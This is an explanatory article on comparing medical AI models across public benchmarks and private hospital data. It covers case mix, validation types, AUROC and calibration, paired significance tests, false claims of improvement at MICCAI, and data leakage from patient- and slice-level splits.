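# Comparing Medical AI Methods on Public Benchmarks and Private Hospital Data

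## Public benchmarks, private hospital data and the scores compared on them

Medical AI models are used to detect disease on X-rays and tissue slides, estimate a patient's risk of deterioration from their records, or answer questions about clinical notes. Researchers test these models on patients whose diagnosis or outcome is already known and score the answers. Some use a public benchmark, which is a dataset with a defined task and test set that outside researchers can obtain to rerun the comparison. Others use private hospital data, which are records or images that a hospital or company does not share with outside researchers. Scores from the two kinds of data may not be directly comparable, even though they are published in the same units.

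Suppose one team reports an AUROC of 0.95 for its pneumonia detector on a public set of chest X-rays, and another reports 0.91 on X-rays from its own hospital. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The public team's detector puts about 95 of 100 such pairs in the right order, and the hospital team's about 91. This does not show that the public team has the better method, because the two teams tested on different X-rays.

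Case mix is the make-up of the tested group: patients' ages, how severe their disease is, what other illnesses they have and how they came to have the test. Suppose a model ranks an obvious pneumonia above a healthy chest 99% of the time and a faint pneumonia above a healthy chest 85% of the time. AUROC averages over the diseased patients, so if 70% of the pneumonias are obvious, the model scores 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.95. If only 40% are obvious, it scores 0.91. The difference in case mix alone produces the whole gap between the teams. The effect also occurs in real data. According to *Prognostic Research in Traumatic Brain Injury*, a review of outcome prediction after head injury, models separated good from bad outcomes substantially better in unselected cohorts than in randomised trials.

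Label errors could produce the same gap. In most of the large public chest X-ray sets, software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and it makes mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that the software marked as pneumonia even though it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." If one in ten of the "pneumonia" patients in a test set is actually healthy, a model that scores 0.95 on correct labels falls to about 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, because a mislabeled healthy patient outranks a correctly labeled one half the time. Label errors can also raise a model's score if it learned from the same software's output and picked up the same mistakes.

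The teams may also have trained on different amounts of data. If the public set had 100,000 images and the hospital 5,000, the lower score may reflect a shortage of images more than a weak method. Each team also chose which X-rays to train on and which to keep for the test, and a careless split can put images of one patient in both the training and test sets. When the reported score is an average, it also depends on which diseases are included. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested one trained network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network's average AUROC was 0.847 over 14 findings, 0.857 over a selection of eight and 0.829 over a selection of ten.

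Rafferty and Rajan ran a real experiment close to the invented case. They trained one image-recognition network, DenseNet161, separately on each of four public collections, using the same training method, the same six labels and only one type of X-ray view. They then tested each copy on held-out patients from its own collection.

| Dataset | Where the X-rays come from | "No finding" as a share of all labels | AUROC |
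|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, USA | 23% | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, USA | 45% | 0.879 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, USA | 69% | 0.921 |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain | 75% | 0.944 |

The method is the same in every row, yet the scores differ by almost 0.10, more than twice the gap between the two invented teams. Rafferty and Rajan also trained six other networks. The weakest of the seven on PadChest (0.923) scored above the strongest on any of the other three collections, so a ranking of these networks by published score would mostly reflect which dataset each was tested on. The scores rise with the share of normal X-rays, which fits the case-mix explanation, but the four collections also differ in size, scanners and labelling, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

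### Who can obtain the data

Researchers can get medical data through three levels of access. One is open download, where anyone can download the files and use them under a licence. PhysioNet, a biomedical data platform that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs with NIH funding, offers most of its resources this way.

Credentialed access means that the data holder admits named researchers after they pass identity checks, complete training and sign a data use agreement. The best-known example, also on PhysioNet, is *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), a de-identified database of 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2022, with 94,458 intensive care stays. Every user has to qualify individually (PhysioNet, *What is credentialing?*), so one member of a team cannot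 pass the files to another. MIMIC-IV becomes a benchmark only when somebody fixes a task, a group of patients and a test set.

The remaining level is private data, which can come from the same hospital as public data. In November 2022 the MIMIC-IV team withdrew 15,748 patients from the database to keep as an internal test set, though they had been treated at the same hospital as the patients who remained. After some paperwork, outside researchers can study the remaining patients' data, but they cannot see the withdrawn data. "Private" therefore describes who may see the data and doesn't imply that they are better or more realistic.

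### Splits, sites and two kinds of validation

A split divides a dataset into training, validation and test parts. In the common 80/10/10 split of 5,000 patients, the model learns from 4,000, and its developers use 500 to make choices such as when to stop training and score it on the last 500. In a patient-level split, all of a patient's data go into the same part, so someone with six X-rays has all six in training or all six in the test. Rafferty and Rajan split their four collections this way.

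In machine learning, "validation" often means the tuning part just described, while medical statisticians use it for the final test. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, uses "evaluation" instead to avoid this ambiguity. The two compound terms are safer because both refer to testing a finished model.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as the training data. All four scores in the table are internal. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) reject the common practice of calling a randomly chosen test set "independent", because the training and test sets come from one source and share its peculiarities even when they have no patients in common.

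External validation is testing a model on patients from a source that contributed nothing to training, usually another site, meaning another hospital or institution. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai chest X-ray system with a mean AUROC of 0.994 on data like those it was developed on and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also count patients from a later period as external, even though they may come from the original hospital. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues call this, more specifically, "temporal validation".

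In the invented case both scores are probably internal. Neither team has yet tried its detector on anyone else's patients.

### What the scores measure

Most diagnostic models produce a number for each patient, such as a probability of pneumonia. To act on it, someone has to choose a threshold above which the model flags the patient. For example, in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, a model might flag 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 without pneumonia.

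Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 0.90. The chance that a flagged patient has the disease depends on both figures and on how common the disease is.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 0.89 here. A model that never flags anybody would score higher, at 0.90, because most patients are healthy. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the accuracies within each class, which gives the real model (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 and the other (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

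Balanced accuracy averages sensitivity and specificity, so it treats them as equally important, which Van Calster and colleagues consider almost never true in medicine. They were criticizing the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), but balanced accuracy is the same quantity on a different scale, so the criticism applies to it too. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a 10% threshold for choosing the more extensive operation. This means they accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer, so they treat missing a cancer as the worse error.

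AUROC is calculated without a threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model scores two patients with pneumonia 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model orders all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although following the model would then mean advising against extensive surgery even for women at extremely high risk. In the five-patient example, a threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two pneumonias before the scores are divided by 100 and neither afterwards, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

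Something similar happens when real models are applied to data from another hospital. Chapagai and colleagues set their network's thresholds on NIH data and then applied it, unchanged, to X-rays from Stanford. Its sensitivity for edema, fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or roughly one case found out of 121. The network still ranked Stanford patients fairly well, with an AUROC for edema above 0.82, but almost none of them reached the old threshold. Comparing AUROCs alone would not have revealed the drop in sensitivity.

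Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20 of them should have it. If 40 do, the model underestimates the risk by half, however well it ranks the patients. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 destroys calibration, which matters wherever a doctor reads the output as a probability.

All of these figures are estimates from a finite sample. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. A test set a quarter of that size would roughly double the width of the interval, to about 0.87 to 0.95. The hospital team's 0.91 would then be hard to tell from the public team's 0.95, even if the two tests were otherwise the same.

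### Three kinds of reproducibility

Public scores have the obvious advantage that other people can check them, but "checking" can mean several things. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) uses a division taken from *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019), which used the term "replicability".

Technical reproducibility means getting the exact published result from the same code and data. Statistical reproducibility means getting an equivalent result after resampling the data or changing the random seeds. Conceptual reproducibility means that the claim holds in a new setting that matches its description, such as a different dataset for the same task. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) gives the example of repeating a study on patients who have the same disorder but come from different hospitals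 and have different social and demographic characteristics.

An outsider who has the public team's code can test the technical reproducibility of its 0.95 in an afternoon or a week, depending on the computing involved. No outsider can do this for the hospital's 0.91, even with the code, because the data are private. Most of the papers that Wu and colleagues counted also used private data. They give the example of Google's breast cancer detection model, whose results they call nearly impossible to verify.

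A successful rerun doesn't rule out errors in the original evaluation, however. If the public team let the same patients into both the training and test sets, everyone who reruns the code will get 0.95 too. Statistical reproducibility is the more informative check on a narrow lead, but papers often omit the information needed to assess it. McDermott and colleagues found that about 38% of the health papers they examined described the variation around their results, compared with 17% in computer vision.

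Wu and colleagues treat technical reproducibility as the foundation for the other kinds, arguing that without the code and data it is virtually impossible to study how a model behaves in other clinical settings. That claim is too strong for trained models. A hospital can run a vendor's software on its own patients without seeing the training set, and researchers have done this with commercial chest X-ray products. But without the code, it cannot retrain the model to test the training method itself. Wu and colleagues also doubt that conceptual reproducibility is always worth demanding, since a model that works for only one population may still be valuable there.

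### Which method is better, and how well will this model work here?

A method is a way of turning data into a model, including the architecture, the preparation of the inputs and the training procedure. A trained model is the result of applying a method to particular patients' data and setting the thresholds. Someone might compare the two invented scores to judge whether the public team's method is better than the hospital's. A hospital manager instead wants to know how well one trained model will work on that hospital's patients.

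To compare methods, researchers train each one from scratch on the same patients, with the same labels and the same split, and compare the scores. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, did this with 12 algorithms for health records, which they rebuilt in a common framework and trained on MIMIC-IV and another public intensive care dataset. Only relative scores matter in such a comparison, so the ranking stays the same if easy patients raise every algorithm's score by 0.05. Pollet and McDermott even used randomly generated prediction tasks with no clinical purpose alongside tasks written by experts, though they accept that clinically meaningful tasks remain essential when evaluating models for deployment.

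Answering the manager's question requires the method's absolute score, its sensitivity at the threshold in use, and its calibration, all measured on patients who resemble the hospital's own. Whether a rival method would have scored lower doesn't matter.

Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. DenseNet-121 had the higher AUROC each time, by 0.007 to 0.021, but its own AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings that NIH shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi. The lead is weak evidence that DenseNet-121 is the better method, because the two networks' confidence intervals overlap on both the Stanford and Hanoi data. Even a clear lead would not have revealed the missed edema to a radiologist at Stanford.

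The hospital team's score of 0.91 is therefore somewhat useful to that hospital, provided next year's patients resemble those in the test. The public team's 0.95 is of very little use to any hospital outside the benchmark. To find out whose method is better, the teams would have to run both on the same X-rays. The hospital team can do this once it has downloaded the public set and obtained the other team's code, but the public team would need the hospital's permission to use its X-rays.

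## Comparing methods on the same public test set

Suppose the hospital team downloads the public X-rays, gets the other team's code and trains both methods on the same patients. It then runs both models on the same 500 test X-rays, one per patient. The hospital team's method, A, labels 440 correctly (an accuracy of 0.88), and the public team's method, B, labels 445 correctly (0.89). Case mix can no longer explain the difference, because both models were tested on the same patients. The difference could still be due to chance, and A might have scored higher on another 500 patients from the same source.

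### Pairing the errors

Because the test images are the same, the team can also check which ones each model got wrong.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 420 | 20 |
| A wrong | 25 | 35 |

The 420 images that both models got right and the 35 that both got wrong don't help to decide which is better. On the other 45, the models disagreed, and B was right on 25 and A on 20. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (25 − 20)² / 45 = 0.56. Two equally good models would produce a value at least this large about 46% of the time (p = 0.46), so the result gives almost no reason to prefer B. A 95% confidence interval for B's gain in accuracy runs from about −0.016 to 0.036.

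With 5,000 images and the same proportions, B would win 250 disagreements and lose 200. The statistic would rise to 5.6 and p would fall to about 0.02. The gain would still be 0.01, but it would rarely arise by chance. B still might not lead on X-rays from another hospital.

Testing both models on the same 500 patients makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the gain (roughly, how far the estimate typically is from the true value) is 0.013. If the team had tested A on 500 patients and B on a different 500 from the same source, the standard error would have been 0.020, and reaching 0.013 would have taken more than 1,100 patients per model.

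It also means that overlapping confidence intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. In the 5,000-image version, A's 95% interval runs from 0.871 to 0.889 and B's from 0.881 to 0.899. These overlap, although the paired test gives p = 0.02. Both intervals are wider because some sets of patients are harder than others, but a hard set lowers both models' scores, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels out. The overlapping intervals of the two networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested are therefore a reason for caution about which network is better, and a paired analysis of the same X-rays would be the proper check.

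McNemar's test works for right-or-wrong answers. For AUROC, the team can use a paired bootstrap. They draw 500 patients at random with replacement from the 500 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and record the difference between the two models' AUROCs on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval for the gain. If patients have several X-rays each, the team should draw patients instead of images, because X-rays of the same patient are not independent.

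A public test set also stays available for later models. If the hospital team publishes its models' answers for every image, someone with a newer method C can fill in the same table for A and C without running A again. Others can also use the answers to study new questions. For example, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence intervals using existing results from 19 models on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public set of tasks in which a model outlines organs or tumours.

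Rerunning methods on a public test set has limits. Some sets of medical image questions include journal cases that copyright can prevent their makers from sharing, so outsiders can rerun methods only on the open part. A test can also become too easy to separate models. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of exam questions, so no later model can score higher on it.

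### How many images a comparison needs

The required number of test images depends on the gain and on how often the two models disagree. McNemar's test reaches p = 0.05 when the number of images is about 3.84 × (disagreement rate) / (gain)². The models above disagree on 9% of images, so a measured gain of 0.01 needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,500 images. But if B's true advantage is 0.01, the measured gain on 3,500 images will be smaller than that about half the time, and p will be above 0.05. The team needs about 7,000 images for an 80% chance of getting p below 0.05. If the true gain is 0.03, about 800 images give the same chance, because the required number depends on the square of the gain.

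Measuring one model's score takes fewer images, but often more than researchers have. André and colleagues studied this on 12 segmentation tasks, which involve outlining a structure in an image, and 12 classification tasks, which involve assigning a label to it. They used 19 models for each kind of task. For every combination of model and task, they estimated a smooth distribution from the model's real results and treated it as the truth. They drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from that distribution and computed a confidence interval from each. They then measured the intervals' width and their coverage, which is how often they contained the true score. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%.

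An interval 0.10 wide, meaning a score known to within about 0.05 either way, typically required about 50 cases in segmentation and 250 in classification. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 required about 250 cases for segmentation and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy, and 1,000 cases were not enough for AUROC. The number of cases needed varied a lot between tasks, and a quarter of the segmentation results reached a width of 0.05 with fewer than 50.

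Classification needs more test cases than segmentation because each image contributes only one right or wrong answer, whereas a segmentation score averages the model's decisions over every pixel in the image.

Sensitivity and balanced accuracy are less certain when a disease is rare. If only 25 of the 500 X-rays show pneumonia, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by 0.04 and balanced accuracy by 0.02, which is twice the gain the two teams are arguing about. In André and colleagues' experiments, the intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 150 cases to reach about 94% coverage, while those for plain accuracy needed about 50. With 50 cases, the intervals for accuracy failed badly only on datasets with unequal classes.

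The choice of interval matters less than the number of cases, with a few exceptions. The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores as in the procedure above, was the most reliable choice across settings. A more complex variant called BCa was often slightly better for averages but failed for medians, where its coverage fell as the test set grew. For accuracy on fewer than 25 cases, the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, had the best coverage. With so few cases, however, it was of little practical use, because an interval from ten cases was about 0.5 wide. A bootstrap interval took seconds to compute, so computing time is not a good reason to omit it.

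### Claims of better performance at one conference

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, examined how often published comparisons meet this standard. They reviewed the 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading and selective conference on medical image computing, whose main task was classification (126 papers) or segmentation (221). Two researchers read each paper independently, and two others settled disagreements.

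More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods and put the best score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median gain over the second-best method was 0.01 in accuracy for classification and 0.01 in Dice score for segmentation. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images in classification and 62 in segmentation. The invented comparison between A and B is therefore similar to the evidence in a typical classification paper.

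Many papers reported a spread around their scores, but usually not the kind needed for this comparison. No classification paper and only five segmentation papers gave a standard deviation computed on an independent test set. Others gave the spread over repeated training runs, or over the folds of a cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The spread over training runs shows how much a method's score changes with retraining, but not how much it would change with other patients. A claim that method B is better needs both measures, because McNemar's test compares two trained models and does not account for retraining. If retraining B moved its accuracy between 0.87 and 0.90, a lead of 0.01 would depend on which run the team kept, however many test images it had.

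**Estimating the chance of a false claim.** The papers rarely published their models' answers for each image, so Christodoulou and colleagues could not fill in the two-by-two table for them. Two models with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.89 on 500 images could have disagreed on as few as 5 images or as many as 115. Christodoulou and colleagues call the missing quantity model congruence. For classification, it is the share of images that both models got right, which is 420/500, or 0.84, in the table above.

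Once the congruence is known, the published numbers are enough to calculate the probability of a false claim. The leading model alone was right on 500 × (0.89 − 0.84) = 25 images, and the runner-up alone was right on 500 × (0.88 − 0.84) = 20. The calculation starts from a prior that favours neither model and updates it with these counts, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's true rate of being the only one correct. A computer then draws many pairs of rates from these ranges. The probability of a false claim is the fraction of pairs in which the runner-up's rate is at least as high as the leader's. For A and B it is about 0.23.

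The 0.23 is half the p-value from McNemar's test because the two calculations are nearly the same with a neutral prior. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equally good, whereas the 0.23 is the probability that B is no better than A, given the result. This probability can't exceed 0.5 here because B scored higher.

For segmentation, the formula uses the average gain, the number of images, the standard deviation of each method's Dice scores and the correlation between the two methods' scores. Suppose the gain is 0.01 on 62 images and both standard deviations are 0.15. If the scores were uncorrelated, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of 0.21. But both methods tend to do badly on the same difficult images, and with a correlation of 0.67 the standard deviation of the differences is 0.12. The probability of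 a false claim is then about 0.26, and with 620 images it would be about 0.02.

Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate the congruence from other data. For classification, they ran five network architectures on 12 imaging tasks and took the median, 0.67. For segmentation, they used the correlations between the 19 methods in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, whose median was also 0.67. The standard deviations were often missing too, so they estimated them from the average scores.

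The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a classification study would need a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01. A segmentation study would need about ten times the median, or 620.

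The percentages cover only some of the 347 papers. To be included, a paper needed a distinct test set of known size and accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers qualified. Classification papers that reported only AUROC, for example, were excluded. The 86% for classification is therefore 37 of 43 papers, all from one year of one conference.

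A paper with a 6% probability of a false claim counts towards the 86% just as a paper with a 45% probability does, so the 86% is not the share of claims that are false. If the probabilities are right, the two thresholds together imply that the leading method was no better than the runner-up in about 19% to 38% of the classification papers and about 9% to 23% of the segmentation papers. Most of the claimed improvements would then be real, but the papers don't contain enough evidence to tell which ones.

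The assumed congruence probably makes the classification figures too high. Two models with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.89 must both be right on at least 0.88 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.77 of the images, so the median congruence of 0.67 is impossible. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore used the nearest possible value, 0.77. That value implies that the two models never fail on the same image, which is unlikely when some X-rays are blurred or mislabeled. This assumption raises the probability of a false claim in the example from 0.23 to 0.32, enough to move the paper into the group above 30%. They make the same substitution whenever the average accuracy of the two models is above about 0.835.

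Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with congruences of 0.47 and 0.83, and their conclusions held. But for the most accurate models, even 0.83 is below the minimum and is replaced in the same way, so the check does not remove the problem. It could affect the 58% figure most. The 5% threshold is safer, at least for a typical paper. With accuracies near 0.88 and a gain of 0.01 on 500 images, the probability falls below 5% only if the two models disagree on seven images or fewer.

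### Trying many methods on one test set

The calculations so far assume a single comparison of two methods. Researchers make far more attempts than that on public test sets, and the best of many attempts will look better than it is.

Suppose 100 teams each build a method with a true accuracy of 0.90 and test it on the same 500 images, and that the methods make their errors independently. Each score will typically land within about 0.013 (one standard error) of 0.90. The highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, at roughly 0.93. Its team can report a lead of 0.03 over the average competitor, three times the median gain at MICCAI, although all the methods are equally good. On 500 new images from the same source, the winner's expected score would be 0.90.

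Real methods share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the errors of the 100 methods were as strongly related as those of A and B, the best would score about 0.92. A larger test set also helps. With 5,000 images and independent errors, the best method would score about 0.91. Testing fewer methods helps little, since the best of ten independent methods on 500 images would still score about 0.92.

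Significance tests have the same problem. Suppose each of the 100 teams compares its method with an established baseline that is equally good. At a threshold of p = 0.05, about five will find a significant difference, and two or three of those will find that their own method is better. If only those two or three teams publish, every published result will be a false positive. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0005 for 100 teams. With only three comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.017, so B's p-value of 0.02 in the 5,000-image version would not be significant.

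In practice, nobody knows how many comparisons to correct for. A team knows how many versions of its own method it tried, but it doesn't know how many other teams tried methods on the same images and abandoned them. Later teams also read the published results and copy the designs that scored well, so the test set influences new methods even when their developers test on it only once.

A single team can largely avoid adding to the problem by choosing among its versions on the validation part and running only the final one on the test part. Readers cannot verify this for some papers. When a paper had only a training part and a "validation" part, Christodoulou and colleagues treated the validation part as the test set because the results came from it. If the developers had also used that part to choose settings, the published gain was inflated. The formula for false claims does not correct for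 this, so its probabilities are too low for such papers. The congruence assumption has the opposite effect, and the published data do not show which effect is larger.

### One database, different patients

Two teams that name the same public image test set usually mean the same files. With hospital records, however, each team that uses a database such as MIMIC-IV has to decide which patients to include and how to turn their admissions, laboratory results and prescriptions into model inputs. Two papers can therefore both report "mortality prediction on MIMIC" but have tested on different patients.

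Suppose two teams use the same model to predict death in hospital from the first six hours of an intensive care stay. One includes every stay that lasted at least six hours. The other also drops stays shorter than a day, perhaps because an earlier paper did. Among the first team's patients who die, 30% do so within the first day. These are mostly the sickest patients, and the model ranks them above survivors 97% of the time, compared with 80% for those who die later. The first team's AUROC is then 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.85. If the model still ranks the later deaths above the remaining survivors 80% of the time, the second team's AUROC is 0.80. A reader would probably conclude that the first team had the better method.

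How a team prepares the inputs can matter as much. Doctors tend to measure lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, when they suspect serious illness, so a missing result is a sign that the patient seemed well. If one team fills the gaps with the average value and the other adds a "not measured" flag, the second team gives its model extra information. That model's higher score may then have nothing to do with the algorithm that the paper presents as new.

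In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark tried to rebuild the patient groups used in published studies of mortality prediction on MIMIC from each study's description. They often ended up with a substantially different number of patients, even though they were among the researchers behind the MIMIC databases and knew the data well. A description such as "adult patients in intensive care" leaves too many decisions open.

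Published code would settle most of those decisions, but Wu and colleagues found that papers on electronic health records shared code less often than papers on any other topic they compared. The exact rates are uncertain because they counted links to code with an automatic text search, which agreed with a manual check in 87% of 30 papers. Wu and colleagues also point out that many studies reuse data preparation code from earlier work that nobody has carefully checked, so a mistake in shared code spreads to every paper that builds on it.

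Common data formats remove part of the difficulty. The OMOP Common Data Model, maintained by the international research community OHDSI, gives hospital databases the same tables and the same codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. A team can then write one query for "first intensive care stay, adult, at least 24 hours" and run it on any database in that format. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is simpler and aimed at machine learning. It stores a patient's history as a list of events, each with a time, a code and sometimes a numerical value, so the same model code can read data from different hospitals. Wu and colleagues describe adoption of both as still incomplete.

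However, two teams can both store MIMIC-IV in MEDS and still disagree about whether to include a stay of 20 hours. For a paired comparison, they need the same list of patients, moment of prediction and definition of the outcome. Their data preparation can differ. If a team considers its handling of missing lactate part of its method, it can keep it, and the comparison is then between two complete pipelines. To find out whether the new algorithm itself helps, the team has to give both algorithms the same inputs, as Pollet and McDermott did.

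Two teams that have published results on different groups of patients can still compare their methods if they kept their predictions for each patient. They can take the patients who appear in both test sets, check that neither team trained on any of them, and fill in the two-by-two table for those patients alone.

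## Leakage between training and test data within one dataset

The comparisons so far have assumed that the test patients are new to the model. Data leakage breaks that assumption, either because the model receives information during development that it would not have for a new patient, or because the test cases are so similar to the training cases that they are a weak test of performance on new patients. Leakage usually raises the score, and the code still runs normally.

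The mistake is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. Most of those fields are medical. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they suggest this may be because medical researchers check published work more carefully. They also think the total is a vast underestimate. The list doesn't show what share of medical AI papers have leakage. One radiology review on the list found faults in 39 of 50 papers and another in 16 of 62, but the reviewers were not looking for quite the same faults.

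### Several images of one patient

Six chest X-rays of one patient show the same ribs, the same heart outline and perhaps the same pacemaker. If a random split of the images puts five in training and one in the test set, the model can learn to associate that chest with the label "pneumonia" and get the sixth image right without learning anything about pneumonia. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image prevents this.

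The problem is worse for MRI, because a scan is a stack of slices and researchers often train on single slices. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect using scans of healthy people and of people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. They took eight slices from each person's scan and trained three image-recognition networks to tell patients from controls. They cross-validated each network twice, once with all of a person's slices in the same fold and once with everyone's slices divided among the folds at random. When a random fifth of the slices is held out for testing, the chance that none of the other seven slices from a test slice's scan is in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 80,000.

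| Dataset | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, small samples | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia (Parkinson's, private) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The ranges cover the three networks. For one of them, a VGG16 with all its layers retrained, splitting by slice raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on ADNI, 31 on OASIS, 47 on PPMI and 55 on Versilia. Half of the people in each set were patients, so chance accuracy was 50%, and the networks had learned nothing about Parkinson's disease that carried over to new people. Cutting the OASIS set from 200 people to 34 lowered the scores under the split by person, as expected with less data, but the scores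 under the split by slice reached 99% for all three networks.

In the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random label, "patient" or "control". A brain scan cannot predict a random label, so a model should score about 50% on new people, and the networks did. When the slices were split at random, the same networks scored 94% to 96%. The only connection between a test slice and its label was the person it came from, whose other slices had the same label in training. The networks must therefore have recognised the person and repeated the label. If each slice had received its own random label, recognising the person would not have helped, and the score would have stayed near 50% despite the leak.

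With the data split by slice, the retrained VGG16 scored 97% on the true diagnoses and 95% on the random ones, so the 97% is almost no evidence that the network can detect Alzheimer's disease. An earlier paper reported 96% on the same 200 people with a similar network, and its published code shows that it also split by slice. The scores under the split by person may be somewhat too low, because the networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly. Yagis and colleagues accept that reducing this overfitting might have narrowed the gap between the two splits.

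How much a leak raises test accuracy depends on the data. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, studied optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images tissue in slices micrometres apart. They trained the same small network on several public datasets. On retinal images from 45 people, its accuracy was 90% when the data were split by image and 60% when they were split by person. On breast tissue, the figures were 97.8% and 93.5%. Tampu and colleagues suspect that the breast task was easier, leaving less room for the leak to raise accuracy.

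In the second version of Kermany's dataset, the most popular of the retinal sets Tampu and colleagues studied, the supplied training and test parts overlapped by 92%, and some images appeared in both. The network scored 91% on that split, 77% when Tampu and colleagues divided the images again at random, and 67% when they kept each patient's images in the same part. The third version removed the overlap, and the network scored 70% on its supplied split. Several published studies had used the second version as supplied and reported scores above 95%.

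Leakage also occurs when recordings are cut into pieces and the same person's pieces end up in both training and test data. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* reports that keeping each person's five-second pieces of EEG together lowered accuracy by 28, 13 and 4 percentage points on three datasets, though the smallest drop could be chance. A widely used brain tumour dataset has 3,064 image slices from only 233 patients, so a random split by image almost inevitably puts slices from the same patient in both training and test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that, in one collection derived from this dataset, 95.5% of the test images it could trace came from patients who also had images in the training data.

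### Repeat visits

Training on whole scans instead of slices prevents slices of the same scan from appearing in both the training and test data, but scans from a patient's different visits can still be split between the two. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a three-dimensional network to classify scans from 111 people in the ADNI collection, most of whom had returned for several visits, as healthy, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's. Accuracy was 97% when visits from the same person could fall on both sides of the split and 67% when they could not.

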